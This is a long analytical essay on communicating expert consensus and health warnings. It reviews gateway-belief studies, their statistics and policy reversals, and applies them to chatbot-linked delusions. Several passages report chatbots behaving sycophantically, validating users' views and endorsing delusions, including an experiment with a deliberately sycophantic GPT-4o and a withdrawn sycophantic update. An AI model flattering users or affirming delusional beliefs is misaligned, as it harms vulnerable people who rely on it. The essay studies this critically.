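They tested the theory on 1,104 Americans, who first estimated what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening. Participants also rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how strongly they believed that climate change was happening, how much humans were causing it, how worried they were and whether people should do more about it. Ten groups then saw the 97% figure in various forms, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group read unrelated news stories. Everyone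 then answered the questions again.

Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 12.8 points more in the message groups than in the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues then used a path model, a set of linked equations, to estimate how strongly a change in one answer was associated with a change in the next. Each one-point rise in estimated agreement was associated with a rise of 0.12 points in the belief that climate change was happening and 0.15 points in the belief that humans were causing it. Changes in those beliefs, and in worry, were associated with changes in support for action.

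The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points. At 0.12 per point, that raised belief that climate change is happening by about 1.5 points. Across all the paths in the chain, the message raised support for action by about half a point on the 100-point scale.

### Kahan's reanalysis

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, had long argued that people accept or reject news of a scientific consensus depending on which side their social group has taken. His 2017 paper, *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, used the public 2015 data to compare the message groups with the control group on every question, a comparison the original paper had left out.

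| Answer | Extra rise in the message groups, in points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scientists who agree | 12.8 | Yes |
| Humans are causing climate change | 3.9 | Yes |
| Worry | 2.8 | Yes |
| Climate change is happening | 2.5 | No |
| Support for action | 2.1 | No |

The original paper had reported a rise in all five answers, but for the last four it had averaged in the control group, who had read about a new *Star Wars* cartoon, so some of the reported rise came from them. Two of the differences in beliefs and worry remained in Kahan's comparison, but they were tiny, with the message explaining less than 1% of the variation in either answer. The question about human causes also began "Assuming climate change IS happening", so someone who denied climate change could raise their answer without changing their mind.

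Kahan mainly criticized the path model, which had an arrow from the message to perceived consensus but none from the message to any other answer. The model estimated the remaining links from everyone in the study, including the control group. Those links show that people who raised their estimate of scientific agreement also tended to raise their other answers, which might happen whether or not one caused the other. Kahan argued that such a model would look much the same whether the theory was true or false.

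### How the message can work "indirectly" and change nothing

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, blamed the weak results on the lopsided design, which had 989 people in the message groups and only 115 in the control group. This is a fair point, because Kahan's own figures show that the message's effect on support for action could have been anywhere from slightly negative to almost 5 points. They also said they had tested the missing arrows and dropped them because the message had no detectable effect on the other answers once the model accounted for perceived consensus.

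Their broader argument was statistical. A message's total effect is the whole difference it makes to the final answer, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through an intermediate step, here perceived consensus. They wrote that researchers can find an indirect effect without finding a total effect, and that older textbooks were wrong to require both. Most statisticians would now accept this, but it is weak support for the theory, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people see a consensus message and 1,000 don't, and everyone then rates their belief in the claim from 0 to 100.

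| Group | People who think few experts agree | People who think most experts agree | Average belief in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 800, with an average belief of 50 | 200, with an average belief of 60 | 52 |
| Message | 300, with an average belief of 45 | 700, with an average belief of 55 | 52 |

The message raises the share of people who think most experts agree from 20% to 70%. With or without the message, people who think so believe the claim 10 points more strongly than people who don't. The indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If individual ratings typically vary by about 20 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.9 to 6.1, so the indirect effect is statistically significant. Yet average belief is 52 in both groups, so the total effect is zero.

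The table would look the same whether the message had two opposite effects on belief or none. A supporter of the gateway model could say that it added 5 points by showing people that experts agree and took away 5 points in some other way, perhaps by annoying them. But suppose the message changed nobody's belief and only raised estimates of expert agreement among 500 of the 800 people who would otherwise have thought that few experts agreed. If those 500 were already more inclined to believe, averaging 53, the other 300 would average 45. The people who now think most experts agree would be 200 people averaging 60 and 500 averaging 53, for a combined average of 55, as in the table.

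Researchers can't use the table to tell these explanations apart, because they randomised who saw the message but not whose estimate went up. Van der Linden and colleagues reduced the problem by analysing changes in each person's answers, which removes differences in people's initial answers. It does not remove differences in how readily people change their answers, and someone who readily revises one answer may well revise the next.

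A real experiment produced results close to those in the invented table. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, gave 696 psychology students in New Zealand one of several messages or none. The 97% climate message raised estimates of agreement from 79% to 92%. Afterwards, belief in human-caused climate change averaged 5.47 out of 7 among students who saw that message and 5.44 among those who saw none, a difference easily explained by chance. But the indirect effect was statistically significant, at 0.16 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). Kerr and Wilson took this as support for the theory, but accepted that a single message might have little practical value. An agency deciding whether to publish such a message needs to know the total effect, which is the difference in belief between people who see it and people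 who don't.

### The larger replication

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. To hide the experiment's purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told participants that a computer had picked the climate statement at random from a large database. This time the message had a significant total effect on every answer.

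But the effects shrank quickly along the chain. In Cohen's d, used earlier for statements about uncertainty, the effect was 0.88 on perceived consensus, between 0.14 and 0.23 on the two beliefs, 0.11 on worry and 0.09 on support for action. Average support on the seven-point scale rose by 0.11 among people who saw the message and by 0.03 among those who did not. Conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, probably in part because they started lower, but their own beliefs did not change more than liberals' did.

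The replication settled much of the dispute. The 2015 data did not show an effect on support for action, as Kahan had said, but the larger study found one, as van der Linden and colleagues had said it would. Kahan had objected in advance that almost any trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that readers should judge the size of the effects, and that even small effects from a single sentence are impressive because they might add up over many exposures.

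Nobody has shown that the effects of consensus messages add up, and there is some evidence that they fade. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message raised Americans' estimates of the probability that humans were causing climate change. Six months later, those estimates no longer differed significantly from their level before the message, and support for climate policies never rose.

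### Results from other countries and other subjects

Larger bodies of evidence also show that consensus messages change people's estimates of expert agreement much more than their beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested the 97% message on 10,527 people on six continents.

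| Source | People or experiments | Perceived consensus | Own beliefs | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Linden and colleagues, replication | 6,301 Americans | 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.09 |
| *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* | 43 experiments | 0.55 | 0.12 | – |
| Većkalov and colleagues | 10,527 people in 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.10 | No clear direct effect |

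An effect of 0.12 means there is about a 53% chance that someone who saw the message believes the claim more strongly than someone who didn't. Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and it worked no better than the short one. About 72% of their participants had underestimated scientific agreement beforehand, and the messages worked best on those who had underestimated it most, including people who distrusted climate scientists. A consensus message corrects a mistake about what experts think, so it has little effect where the public isn't making that mistake.

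Health is a closer comparison to chatbots, and the results there are mixed. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, an experiment with 206 people, found that a consensus message weakened belief in a link between vaccines and autism and raised support for vaccination (d = 0.44). But the control group had only 43 people, so the true effect on support could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

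Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, ran a survey and two experiments on COVID-19 vaccines in Poland, with 2,362 people in total. In the survey, people who thought that more medical scientists considered the vaccines safe were much more likely to believe that they worked (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match). In the experiments, some people read that 97% of medical scientists considered the vaccines safe, and others read that 97% considered brushing your teeth important. The vaccine message raised estimates of agreement by about 9 or 10 points, and most of the rise remained a week later. It had no consistent effect on attitudes to the vaccines or plans to get one.

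The strong correlation in the survey was therefore a misleading guide to what a message could do. People who trust scientists probably both believe in the vaccines and assume that scientists agree about them, and telling other people what percentage of scientists agree doesn't make them trust scientists.

*Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* recounts a more encouraging field study in the Czech Republic, in which more people got a COVID-19 vaccine after learning how widely doctors trusted it. Czarnek and Kossowska suggest that the views of practising doctors may carry more weight than those of researchers. They also point to timing, since most Poles had made up their minds before the Polish experiments began, and a consensus message may work better early in a crisis. This is a problem for an agency facing a new harm, because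 experts are least likely to agree early on.

Consensus messages can also irritate people. In the second Polish experiment, people who read the vaccine message felt more strongly that others were trying to impose an opinion on them, which psychologists call reactance. This feeling was stronger among people who distrusted scientists and, to a lesser extent, among those on the political right. But the irritated people did not turn further against the vaccines. Evidence on climate change is similar. An early American study found that the message backfired among strong believers in free markets, but a larger study failed to replicate the result.

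*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI (2026)* extends the research to artificial intelligence. In two experiments, published in February, messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it, but only indirectly, through perceived consensus and the favourable beliefs and hope that went with it. An indirect effect proves little by itself, as the invented table above shows. The experiments also concerned AI's benefits, so they don't show how people would respond to a warning about its harms that experts agree on.

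### Do people believe the number or just repeat it?

Even the large effect on perceived consensus is open to doubt. In the usual experiment, people read that 97% of scientists agree and, minutes later, estimate what percentage agree. In the 2015 data, nearly a third of those who saw the message answered exactly 97%. *Why the effectiveness of simple messages about the scientific consensus* argues that this procedure cannot distinguish people who changed their minds from people repeating what they just read, and that researchers have therefore probably overestimated the benefit.

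Geiger, Većkalov and colleagues replied in *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, using data from the American replication and the 27-country test. Even when they treated every answer at or near 97% as mere repetition, people who had seen the message still gave more accurate estimates than those who had not. They also found that people who answered 97% felt more persuaded, and changed their own beliefs slightly more, than people who gave another number. They would have expected the reverse if the 97% answers came only from memory.

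The reply deals well with the objection about memory but less well with the possibility that participants wanted to please the researchers. Such participants would probably repeat the number, call the message persuasive and raise their other answers slightly. The real effect on perceived consensus is probably smaller than the published one but well above zero. The dispute matters less to an agency than it might seem, because the effects on beliefs are small even if every answer was sincere.

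Outside the laboratory, people who are told that experts agree also hear that claim disputed. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a consensus message alone raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by almost 20 points. When people then read a message disputing the consensus, the gain fell to half a point. A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public about scientific agreement preserved about a third of the gain, and a more detailed warning preserved about two thirds. The claim about climate science was well founded. An agency that overstated agreement about chatbots could expect a worse result, because its critics could quote respected psychiatrists who disagree.

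### What agreement suggests about the experts

Someone who hears that 97% of scientists agree learns something about the scientists as well as about the claim. They might conclude that the scientists are competent and have all found the truth, or that the scientists share the same bias. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias.

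Belief rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists. As agreement rose, people also rated the agreeing scientists as more skilled and more biased. These ratings accounted for about 45% of the message's effect on belief in the main sample, but only 9% in one of two further samples. About a quarter of participants tended to believe the claim less as agreement rose. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief, but this is weak evidence of suspicion because about half would do so if their answers fluctuated at random. The result does suggest that an authority gains nothing by making near-unanimous experts sound completely unanimous.

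Explaining where the agreement came from helped. Participants who also read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science believed the claim about 2.4 points more strongly, on a scale of 100, than those who saw only the percentages. An agency could likewise describe what its experts examined and how they reached their view.

### When agreement is evidence

The experiments show how consensus messages affect readers, but an agency also has to ask whether readers should trust the agreement. Experts can agree because they have all found the truth, or just because they read the same paper. Suppose we at first think a claim equally likely to be true or false, and each expert has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. One expert who thinks it true raises the odds from even to 1.5 to 1 (60 to 40). If ten experts judge independently and all think it true, we multiply the odds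 by 1.5 ten times, which gives about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

Suppose a suspected AI harm is as likely to be real as not, and ten experts, each right 60% of the time, all say it is real. If they judged independently, the probability that it is real is about 98%. If all ten relied on the same study, and so are right or wrong together, they count as one expert and the probability is only 60%. If they relied on three independent sources, it is about 77%. The headline "ten out of ten experts agree" would be accurate in all three cases.

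Readers seldom discount repeated evidence on their own. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil ran four experiments in which people read several reports that reached the same conclusion. The reports drew on several independent sources for some readers and on a single source for others, but both groups were equally confident in the conclusion. This happened even when people had just said that independent sources were more believable. An authority therefore has to count the independent sources itself before it speaks.

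Counting independent sources of evidence matters a great deal for chatbots, because the press cases, the chat logs and the survey overlap, and clinicians who comment are likely to have read the same few hospital studies. Ten clinicians could sincerely agree that chatbots worsen psychosis while relying on perhaps three separate bodies of evidence.

The philosopher Boaz Miller asked in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) when we can take agreement among researchers as a sign that they know something. Miller's answer is that knowledge has to be the best explanation of the agreement, ahead of others such as a shared bias or a common enemy. Three conditions make this likely:

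1. The researchers mean the same things by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence.
2. Different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
3. The researchers who agree are a diverse group, so that no single background or interest could account for their agreement.

By 1964 the case against cigarettes met these conditions reasonably well. Even committee members whom the tobacco industry had nominated eventually agreed. The claim that chatbots worsen existing psychosis partly meets the second condition. It does not yet meet the first, because researchers still disagree on what counts as a case. The third is hard to judge until somebody surveys a broad range of specialists, including some who work for the developers.

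An agency could object that Miller's conditions are so demanding that they would rule out almost any claim of agreement about a new harm. That result is roughly right. Few people have studied a new harm, and they usually rely on the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement on an old question. The agency can still issue a warning based on the evidence itself.

### The cost of seeking agreement

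An authority that wants to announce a consensus may also make that consensus less reliable. If committee members know their report will carry more weight when everyone signs, those with doubts come under pressure to keep quiet or accept vague wording. Readers of the unanimous report then can't tell whether the doubters changed their minds or gave in.

The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that expecting scientists to be unanimous harms both their deliberations and their openness with the public. They held that a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of its discussion, which improves when the majority has to take a dissenting minority seriously. They proposed that members agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's position while reporting accurately how many of them disagree.

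A serious objection is that people with an interest in delay can manufacture dissent, as the tobacco companies did. An authority that publicised every dissenter would have helped them. Kerr and Wilson's experiment shows how easily people believe a report of division. The 63% message lowered students' estimates of agreement among climate scientists from 79% to 67%, although the true figure is about 97%.

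Publishing a count, such as "nine members agreed and one did not," avoids much of this difficulty. Saying that "experts are divided" would give the lone dissenter half the weight instead of a tenth. The authority can also publish the dissenter's reasons and any financial interests, so readers can judge whether the doubt is based on the evidence.

### Divided experts and missing surveys

Kerr and Wilson's result is among the few pieces of evidence on what happens when an authority admits that many experts disagree. The 63% message left the students' own belief in climate change unchanged, which suggests that people don't abandon a belief as soon as they hear of disagreement. But these students had known about climate change for years, and most of them accepted it. People who have only just heard of chatbot-linked delusions might respond quite differently, and nobody has tested whether they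 do.

In the same experiment, some students read that 97% of food scientists agree that genetically modified food is safe to eat. Their estimates of agreement rose from 57% to 87%, and they were significantly more likely than the control group to think the food safe. Kerr and Wilson had chosen 97% to match the climate message, and they acknowledge that nobody had measured the true level of agreement. An invented figure therefore changed beliefs at least as well as a genuine one, so a consensus message's success in changing beliefs is not evidence that it is accurate.

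An agency should not give a figure for expert agreement unless someone has measured it. A figure is tempting because it can be persuasive. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that numbers raised people's estimates of agreement more than words did. Climate scientists can cite a figure because surveys of experts and reviews of published research both found about 97% agreement. An agency without a survey should also avoid "most experts" and "the overwhelming majority", because those phrases state a proportion too.

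An agency needs to be very sure before claiming that experts agree. The claim adds little to a warning's effect, and if it turns out to be false, it gives critics an easy target and makes the next warning less credible. Under the threshold rule, if the gain from a true claim is 1 and the loss from a false one is 10, the agency should claim agreement only when it is more than 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, sure that experts agree.

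Researchers can measure agreement even on new subjects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports a study of 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Because experts can move towards the average out of politeness as well as conviction, an agency that wants to know how far agreement is independent should publish the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

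A survey about chatbots and delusions could overstate agreement if many psychiatrists don't reply. Suppose the agency invites 1,000 psychiatrists and 300 reply, of whom 240 think that chatbots can worsen psychosis. That is 80% of those who replied, but the share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if all the others disagreed, to 94%, if they all agreed. Psychiatrists who have seen a case are probably more willing to reply, so 80% is likely to be too high for the whole group.

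The word "may" can also hide how likely experts think a harm is. If ten experts each think there is a 30% chance that chatbots can start psychosis in healthy people, all ten will agree that chatbots "may" do so, although none thinks it likely. "All experts agree that AI may cause psychosis" would then be accurate but misleading. The survey should ask each expert for separate probabilities that chatbots can start a psychosis, worsen one and supply the content of a delusion, and should let people answer that they don't know. It should also report the answers of psychiatrists, epidemiologists and AI researchers separately, because an expert on how models behave may know little about how psychosis develops.

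Until an agency has results like these, it can choose from several kinds of sentence that need less support.

| Sentence | What the agency needs before writing it |
|---|---|
| "Experts agree that long chatbot conversations can worsen psychosis" | A survey on exactly that claim, with few refusals, near-unanimous answers and several independent sources of evidence |
| "Most psychiatrists we surveyed think that..." | A survey of a defined group, published with the response rate and the full range of answers |
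| "Seven of the ten members of our panel think that..." | A recorded vote and the minority's reasons |
| "Researchers disagree about whether chatbots can start a psychosis" | Named researchers who hold each view |
| "We think that..." | The agency's own judgement and the evidence for it |

The last sentence, from the model statement about chatbots, is enough for a first warning. It makes clear whose judgement readers are relying on, and critics can't refute it by finding a psychiatrist who disagrees.

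Once the agency has a panel, it can add the panel's vote to its statement. Members should vote privately before they discuss the evidence and again afterwards, and the agency should publish both counts. It should write "seven of the ten members", never "70% of experts", because the vote covers only the panel. Later panels can vote on the same wording. If the count falls from seven to four after a new study, the agency can report the change and the reason for it, which would be much easier than explaining why experts who "agreed" last year no longer do.

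## Choosing the advice, and changing it when the evidence changes

A parent who has read a panel's verdict on chatbots still needs to know what to do. Authorities need to check their advice separately, because it can do damage even when the claim behind it is right. In the pill, antidepressant and acetaminophen scares, the danger came mainly from what people gave up and what they did instead. An authority can test each piece of advice by asking what people who followed it would have lost if the suspected harm turned out not to exist.

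### Measures that cost little if the suspicion is wrong

Asking patients about chatbots is reasonable even before the evidence is settled. Psychiatrists already ask new patients about sleep, drugs and medication. They can also ask how many hours a day the patient talks to a chatbot, whether this happens at night, and whether the chatbot agrees with ideas that other people doubt. The questions take only a minute or two, so the hospital loses very little if chatbots prove harmless. If chatbots prove harmful, the hospital knows which patients need help and has collected data that researchers lack. However, a patient who already fears surveillance may find the questions threatening.

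| Measure | Who has to act | What people lose if the harm is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Ask patients about chatbot use | Clinicians | A minute or two per appointment |
| Help patients with recent psychosis to avoid long sessions | Patients and clinicians | Some useful or comforting conversations, for a small group |
| Tell families which changes to look out for | Families | Some needless worry |
| Train models not to endorse delusions | Companies | Engineering time, and some replies that users like less |
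| Show every user a warning | All users | Time, and attention that a later warning may need |
| Withdraw the product | All users | The product |

Aiming the advice at people at risk matters even more than keeping its burden low. Suppose heavy chatbot use raises the risk of a psychotic episode by a tenth, and cutting back removes the extra risk. In the general population, this would add about 2.7 first episodes to the background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 people a year, so about 38,000 heavy users would have to cut back for a year to prevent one episode. Among patients who have just had a first episode, follow-up studies suggest that about 28% relapse within a year. A tenth more would be 2.8 extra relapses per 100 patients, so only 36 heavy users in this group would have to cut back for a year to prevent one. A relapse is not the same as a first episode, and the two groups may not respond alike,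 but these differences are unlikely to make up for a thousandfold gap.

The Vanderbilt finding that many cases were in their first episode is weak evidence, but it also supports starting with these patients. Their families should hear the advice too, because they are often the first to notice when someone stops sleeping or begins to confide only in a chatbot. An agency can suggest that relatives contact a doctor early and ask the patient to save the conversations, since a clinician may want to read them.

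Targeted advice will miss people with no known risk. For them, one sentence may be enough, advising them to tell someone they trust about any important belief they have developed with a chatbot before they act on it. That would restore some of the doubt that friends normally supply, and a person with a sensible belief would only need to have a conversation. Telling everyone to stop using chatbots would be far more disruptive. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, 14% of American adults use them for companionship or emotional support.

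### Warnings on the screen

Many legislators have chosen a broader measure, an on-screen warning. California, Colorado, Minnesota and New York have passed laws requiring warnings on social media, and the industry is challenging these laws in court. Tech Policy Press' *State mandated social media warning labels open new front* describes California's version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The warning appears for ten seconds unless the user clicks it away. Once a minor has spent more than three hours on an app, a warning that cannot be dismissed fills three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds and returns every hour.

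Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* (2026) describes a study, published in September, that tested what such warnings should say. Researchers showed 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 messages laid out like an Instagram page. Twelve were health warnings on six topics, one used California's wording, one suggested a break from the screen, as TikTok does, and a control message was about seatbelts. Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media and raised their awareness of the harms. They rated every warning above the seatbelt message, and rated warnings about depression, anxiety and general mental health highest. All the health warnings except those about addiction also rated higher than the suggested break.

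The seatbelt message was a weak comparison because it had nothing to do with social media. The participants also saw all the messages, so they could probably guess which ones the researchers expected to work. The researchers did not measure whether participants then used social media less, but they plan to test this next. An agency that picks whichever wording discourages people most may also end up publishing a causal claim that its scientists would not endorse. One of the messages, for example, stated that using social media "causes sleep problems".

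Warnings change some choices. *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters* cites an online experiment with 2,202 American adolescents, in which 77% of the control group chose a sugary drink, compared with 61% to 65% of those who saw a health warning. But buying a drink is a single choice, usually with an alternative on the same shelf, and a person three hours into a conversation with a chatbot has no comparable moment of choice.

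The most relevant experiment put the warning on a chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Each person sent eight messages. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the conversation:

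- The first banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot slightly less (d between −0.11 and −0.18) and consider it less objective. These two banners did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

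The labels in the experiment may still have had a small, useful effect on users' judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that the strongest banner changed people's belief that they were right by −0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.02. That interval includes reductions of 0.15, the size they had decided in advance would be large enough to matter. The two explicit banners also made people say they were less likely to return to the chatbot. That might matter more for delusions, which develop over weeks or months of use, than for a single quarrel. Still, someone who already believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission is unlikely to give up the belief because of a banner.

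Laws in New York and California require reminders that a chatbot is not human. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may hurt lonely users. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human, and some confide in a chatbot for that reason, because it won't judge them. A reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. Campos-Castillo fears that in extreme cases it could encourage someone to leave "this reality" to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message before suicide. The researchers are drawing on other research, and nobody has measured how often reminders cause such harm. Their argument is still a reason to test even a seemingly harmless measure on vulnerable people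 before requiring it.

Messages that point users towards professional help have had mixed results. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, had 768 students read about an imaginary university chatbot. Those who read that it could not replace professional care were much more aware of its limits (d = 0.96), though some of that effect is probably students repeating what they had just read, as with the consensus messages. Students who were more aware of the limits also had a stronger intention to seek help, but this is only a correlation, and they never used the chatbot. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbots' medical advice, disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with people's willingness to get a second opinion.

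### Changing the product instead

Advice also works only if the person at risk notices a problem and acts on it, which someone losing touch with reality may be unable to do. Changing the chatbot protects people who never read the advice. JCOTS recommends that laws target design features rather than content, and names four: sycophancy, features that make a chatbot seem human, techniques that prolong conversations, and weak ways of ending them. Ibrahim and colleagues also favour improving the model over labelling it. They suggest, for instance, that a chatbot could ask questions to help users think through a conflict before it validates their view.

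JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence that these features cause harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway, because some of the reported harms are extreme and because companies' voluntary commitments did little to reduce the harms of social media. It also asks legislators to require more disclosure and to review each law's effects after passing it. By its count, state legislatures had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026 by August, and 16 states had passed one.

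A recall is a stronger step. The legal scholar Gaia Bernstein proposes a public health approach to AI companions in Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026). A company can replace a chatbot model for all its users in a day, whereas a carmaker recalling a part has to find every car. In a similar step in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. That August it replaced GPT-4o, and users who had grown attached to the model complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers. A regulator who orders a recall should expect the same reaction and plan support for people who lose a companion overnight.

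Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that broad measures cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts that recent tragedies show a need for regulation but opposes bans for all minors, age checks for every user, time limits and reliance on warning labels. Ambrose prefers parental controls, an optional setting that identifies a device's user as a child, and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

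The objection is strong against bans, which take the tool away from everyone to protect a few, but weaker against design changes, which let users keep it. Ambrose also lists "scapegoat sycophancy" among the mistakes, and a law against sycophancy would be hard to write because encouragement and flattery overlap. A regulator could instead set a standard for something narrower, such as how often a model endorses delusions in a published test. Companies would decide how to meet the standard, and the regulator could relax it if the behaviour proved harmless.

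### Three reversals

In the summer of 2019, American doctors began to see young people with severe lung injuries who had recently vaped. On September 6 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people to consider not using any e-cigarettes while it investigated. It also told them not to buy vaping products off the street. The CDC presented the advice as provisional and published new case counts every week.

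Evidence for a narrower cause appeared almost at once. New York's health department had just reported finding vitamin E acetate, an oil used to thicken cannabis liquids, in nearly all the cannabis products it had tested from patients. More than 80% of the first patients in Illinois and Wisconsin said they had vaped THC, the main psychoactive ingredient in cannabis. In November the CDC found the oil in lung fluid from all 29 patients it tested. In December researchers reported it in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people. The CDC dropped its advice against all e-cigarettes in January 2020 and focused on THC products. By February, 2,807 people had been hospitalised or had died, including 68 confirmed deaths.

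The broad warning was reasonable for the first few weeks, when people were dying and nobody knew why. But the correction did not undo its effect on beliefs. In a national survey by the US National Cancer Institute, the share of adults who thought e-cigarettes were more harmful than cigarettes rose from 7% in 2018 to 28% in 2020. Smokers who believed this had less reason to switch. However, vaping among high school students fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 19.6% in early 2020, and fear of the lung injuries may have contributed, along with new limits on flavours and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco. In September, the CDC could have moved THC to the top of its advice and kept the general caution lower down.

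The advice on face masks changed the other way, from less caution to more. In early 2020 the CDC told healthy people that they did not need a mask unless they were caring for someone sick. On February 29 Surgeon General Jerome Adams tweeted that masks were "NOT effective" for the general public and that health workers would be at risk without them. Because masks were scarce, the risk to health workers was the stronger reason for the advice. Officials did not have the evidence to say that masks were ineffective for the public, and neither point prepared people for the advice to change. On April 3 the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, explaining that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

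People changed their behaviour quickly. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, cite a mid-March survey in which 12% of Americans reported wearing a mask. In a CDC survey within a week of the new advice, 62% of adults who had left home in the previous week reported wearing a cloth covering, and by mid-May 76% did. The health research organisation KFF found that trust in the CDC as a source of information on the virus fell from 83% in April to 67% in September. But the White House was publicly contradicting the agency during those months, so the reversal on masks cannot explain the whole fall.

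The American Psychological Association changed its position on violent video games much more slowly. Its 2005 resolution treated the games as a cause of aggressive behaviour and urged makers to reduce the violence in those sold to children. In 2013, while its task force was reviewing the research, about 230 scholars wrote to the association asking it to abandon this position. Its 2015 resolution repeated the link with aggression but added that there was too little evidence to say whether the games lead to criminal violence. In March 2020 the association described the link with aggression as small and warned that blaming violence on games was not scientifically sound.

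In much of this research, "aggression" meant things like shouting, pushing or giving another player a loud blast of noise, but politicians used the findings to explain mass shootings. The association's 2005 resolution could have ruled out that interpretation with one sentence about what the studies had measured. Nobody seems to have tracked whether parents noticed the later changes. The resolution stood for many years partly because no date or event required anyone to review it, as was also true of the official view that nicotine was merely habit-forming.

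### Announcing that advice may change

Admitting uncertainty at the start can protect trust when a statement later proves wrong, as the vaccine experiments showed. Forewarning differs slightly because it tells people that the advice itself may change, and why. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested it on 1,399 Americans in late 2020 in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*. Half first read a 98-word message explaining that science improves as better evidence arrives, so an authority that always follows the best evidence will sometimes have to change its advice. Everyone then read four short passages on COVID-19 guidance, including masks, that emphasised either how the guidance had changed or how it had stayed the same. Afterwards, they rated public health authorities on seven-point scales.

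| Rating | Passages about change | Passages about consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, without forewarning | 4.80 | 5.17 |
| Trustworthiness, with forewarning | 5.08 | 4.98 |
| Expertise, without forewarning | 4.91 | 5.30 |
| Expertise, with forewarning | 5.09 | 5.01 |

Reminding people that advice had changed lowered their ratings of the authorities' expertise and trustworthiness, and forewarning them that it might change removed the drop. But forewarning also made authorities seem less expert when the advice had stayed the same. It raised trustworthiness by 0.28 points if the advice had changed and lowered it by 0.19 if it had not, so it raises trustworthiness on average when the chance of a change is above 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.28), or about 40%. The same calculation for expertise gives about 60%. These thresholds are rough because the differences are small, but a first advisory on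 chatbots and delusions is much more likely than not to change within a few years. Forewarning would make less sense for advice that nobody expects to revise, such as not smoking.

All the changes in the experiment were towards more caution, but an agency that withdraws a warning moves towards less. Gretton and colleagues think people might forgive early caution more readily, but they did not test this. Participants also read the forewarning minutes before the reminders, whereas real advice may change a year later. The forewarning came from researchers, and it might sound like an excuse if it came from the officials who are about to change their advice, so Gretton and colleagues suggest that someone else could deliver it. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* makes a similar suggestion.

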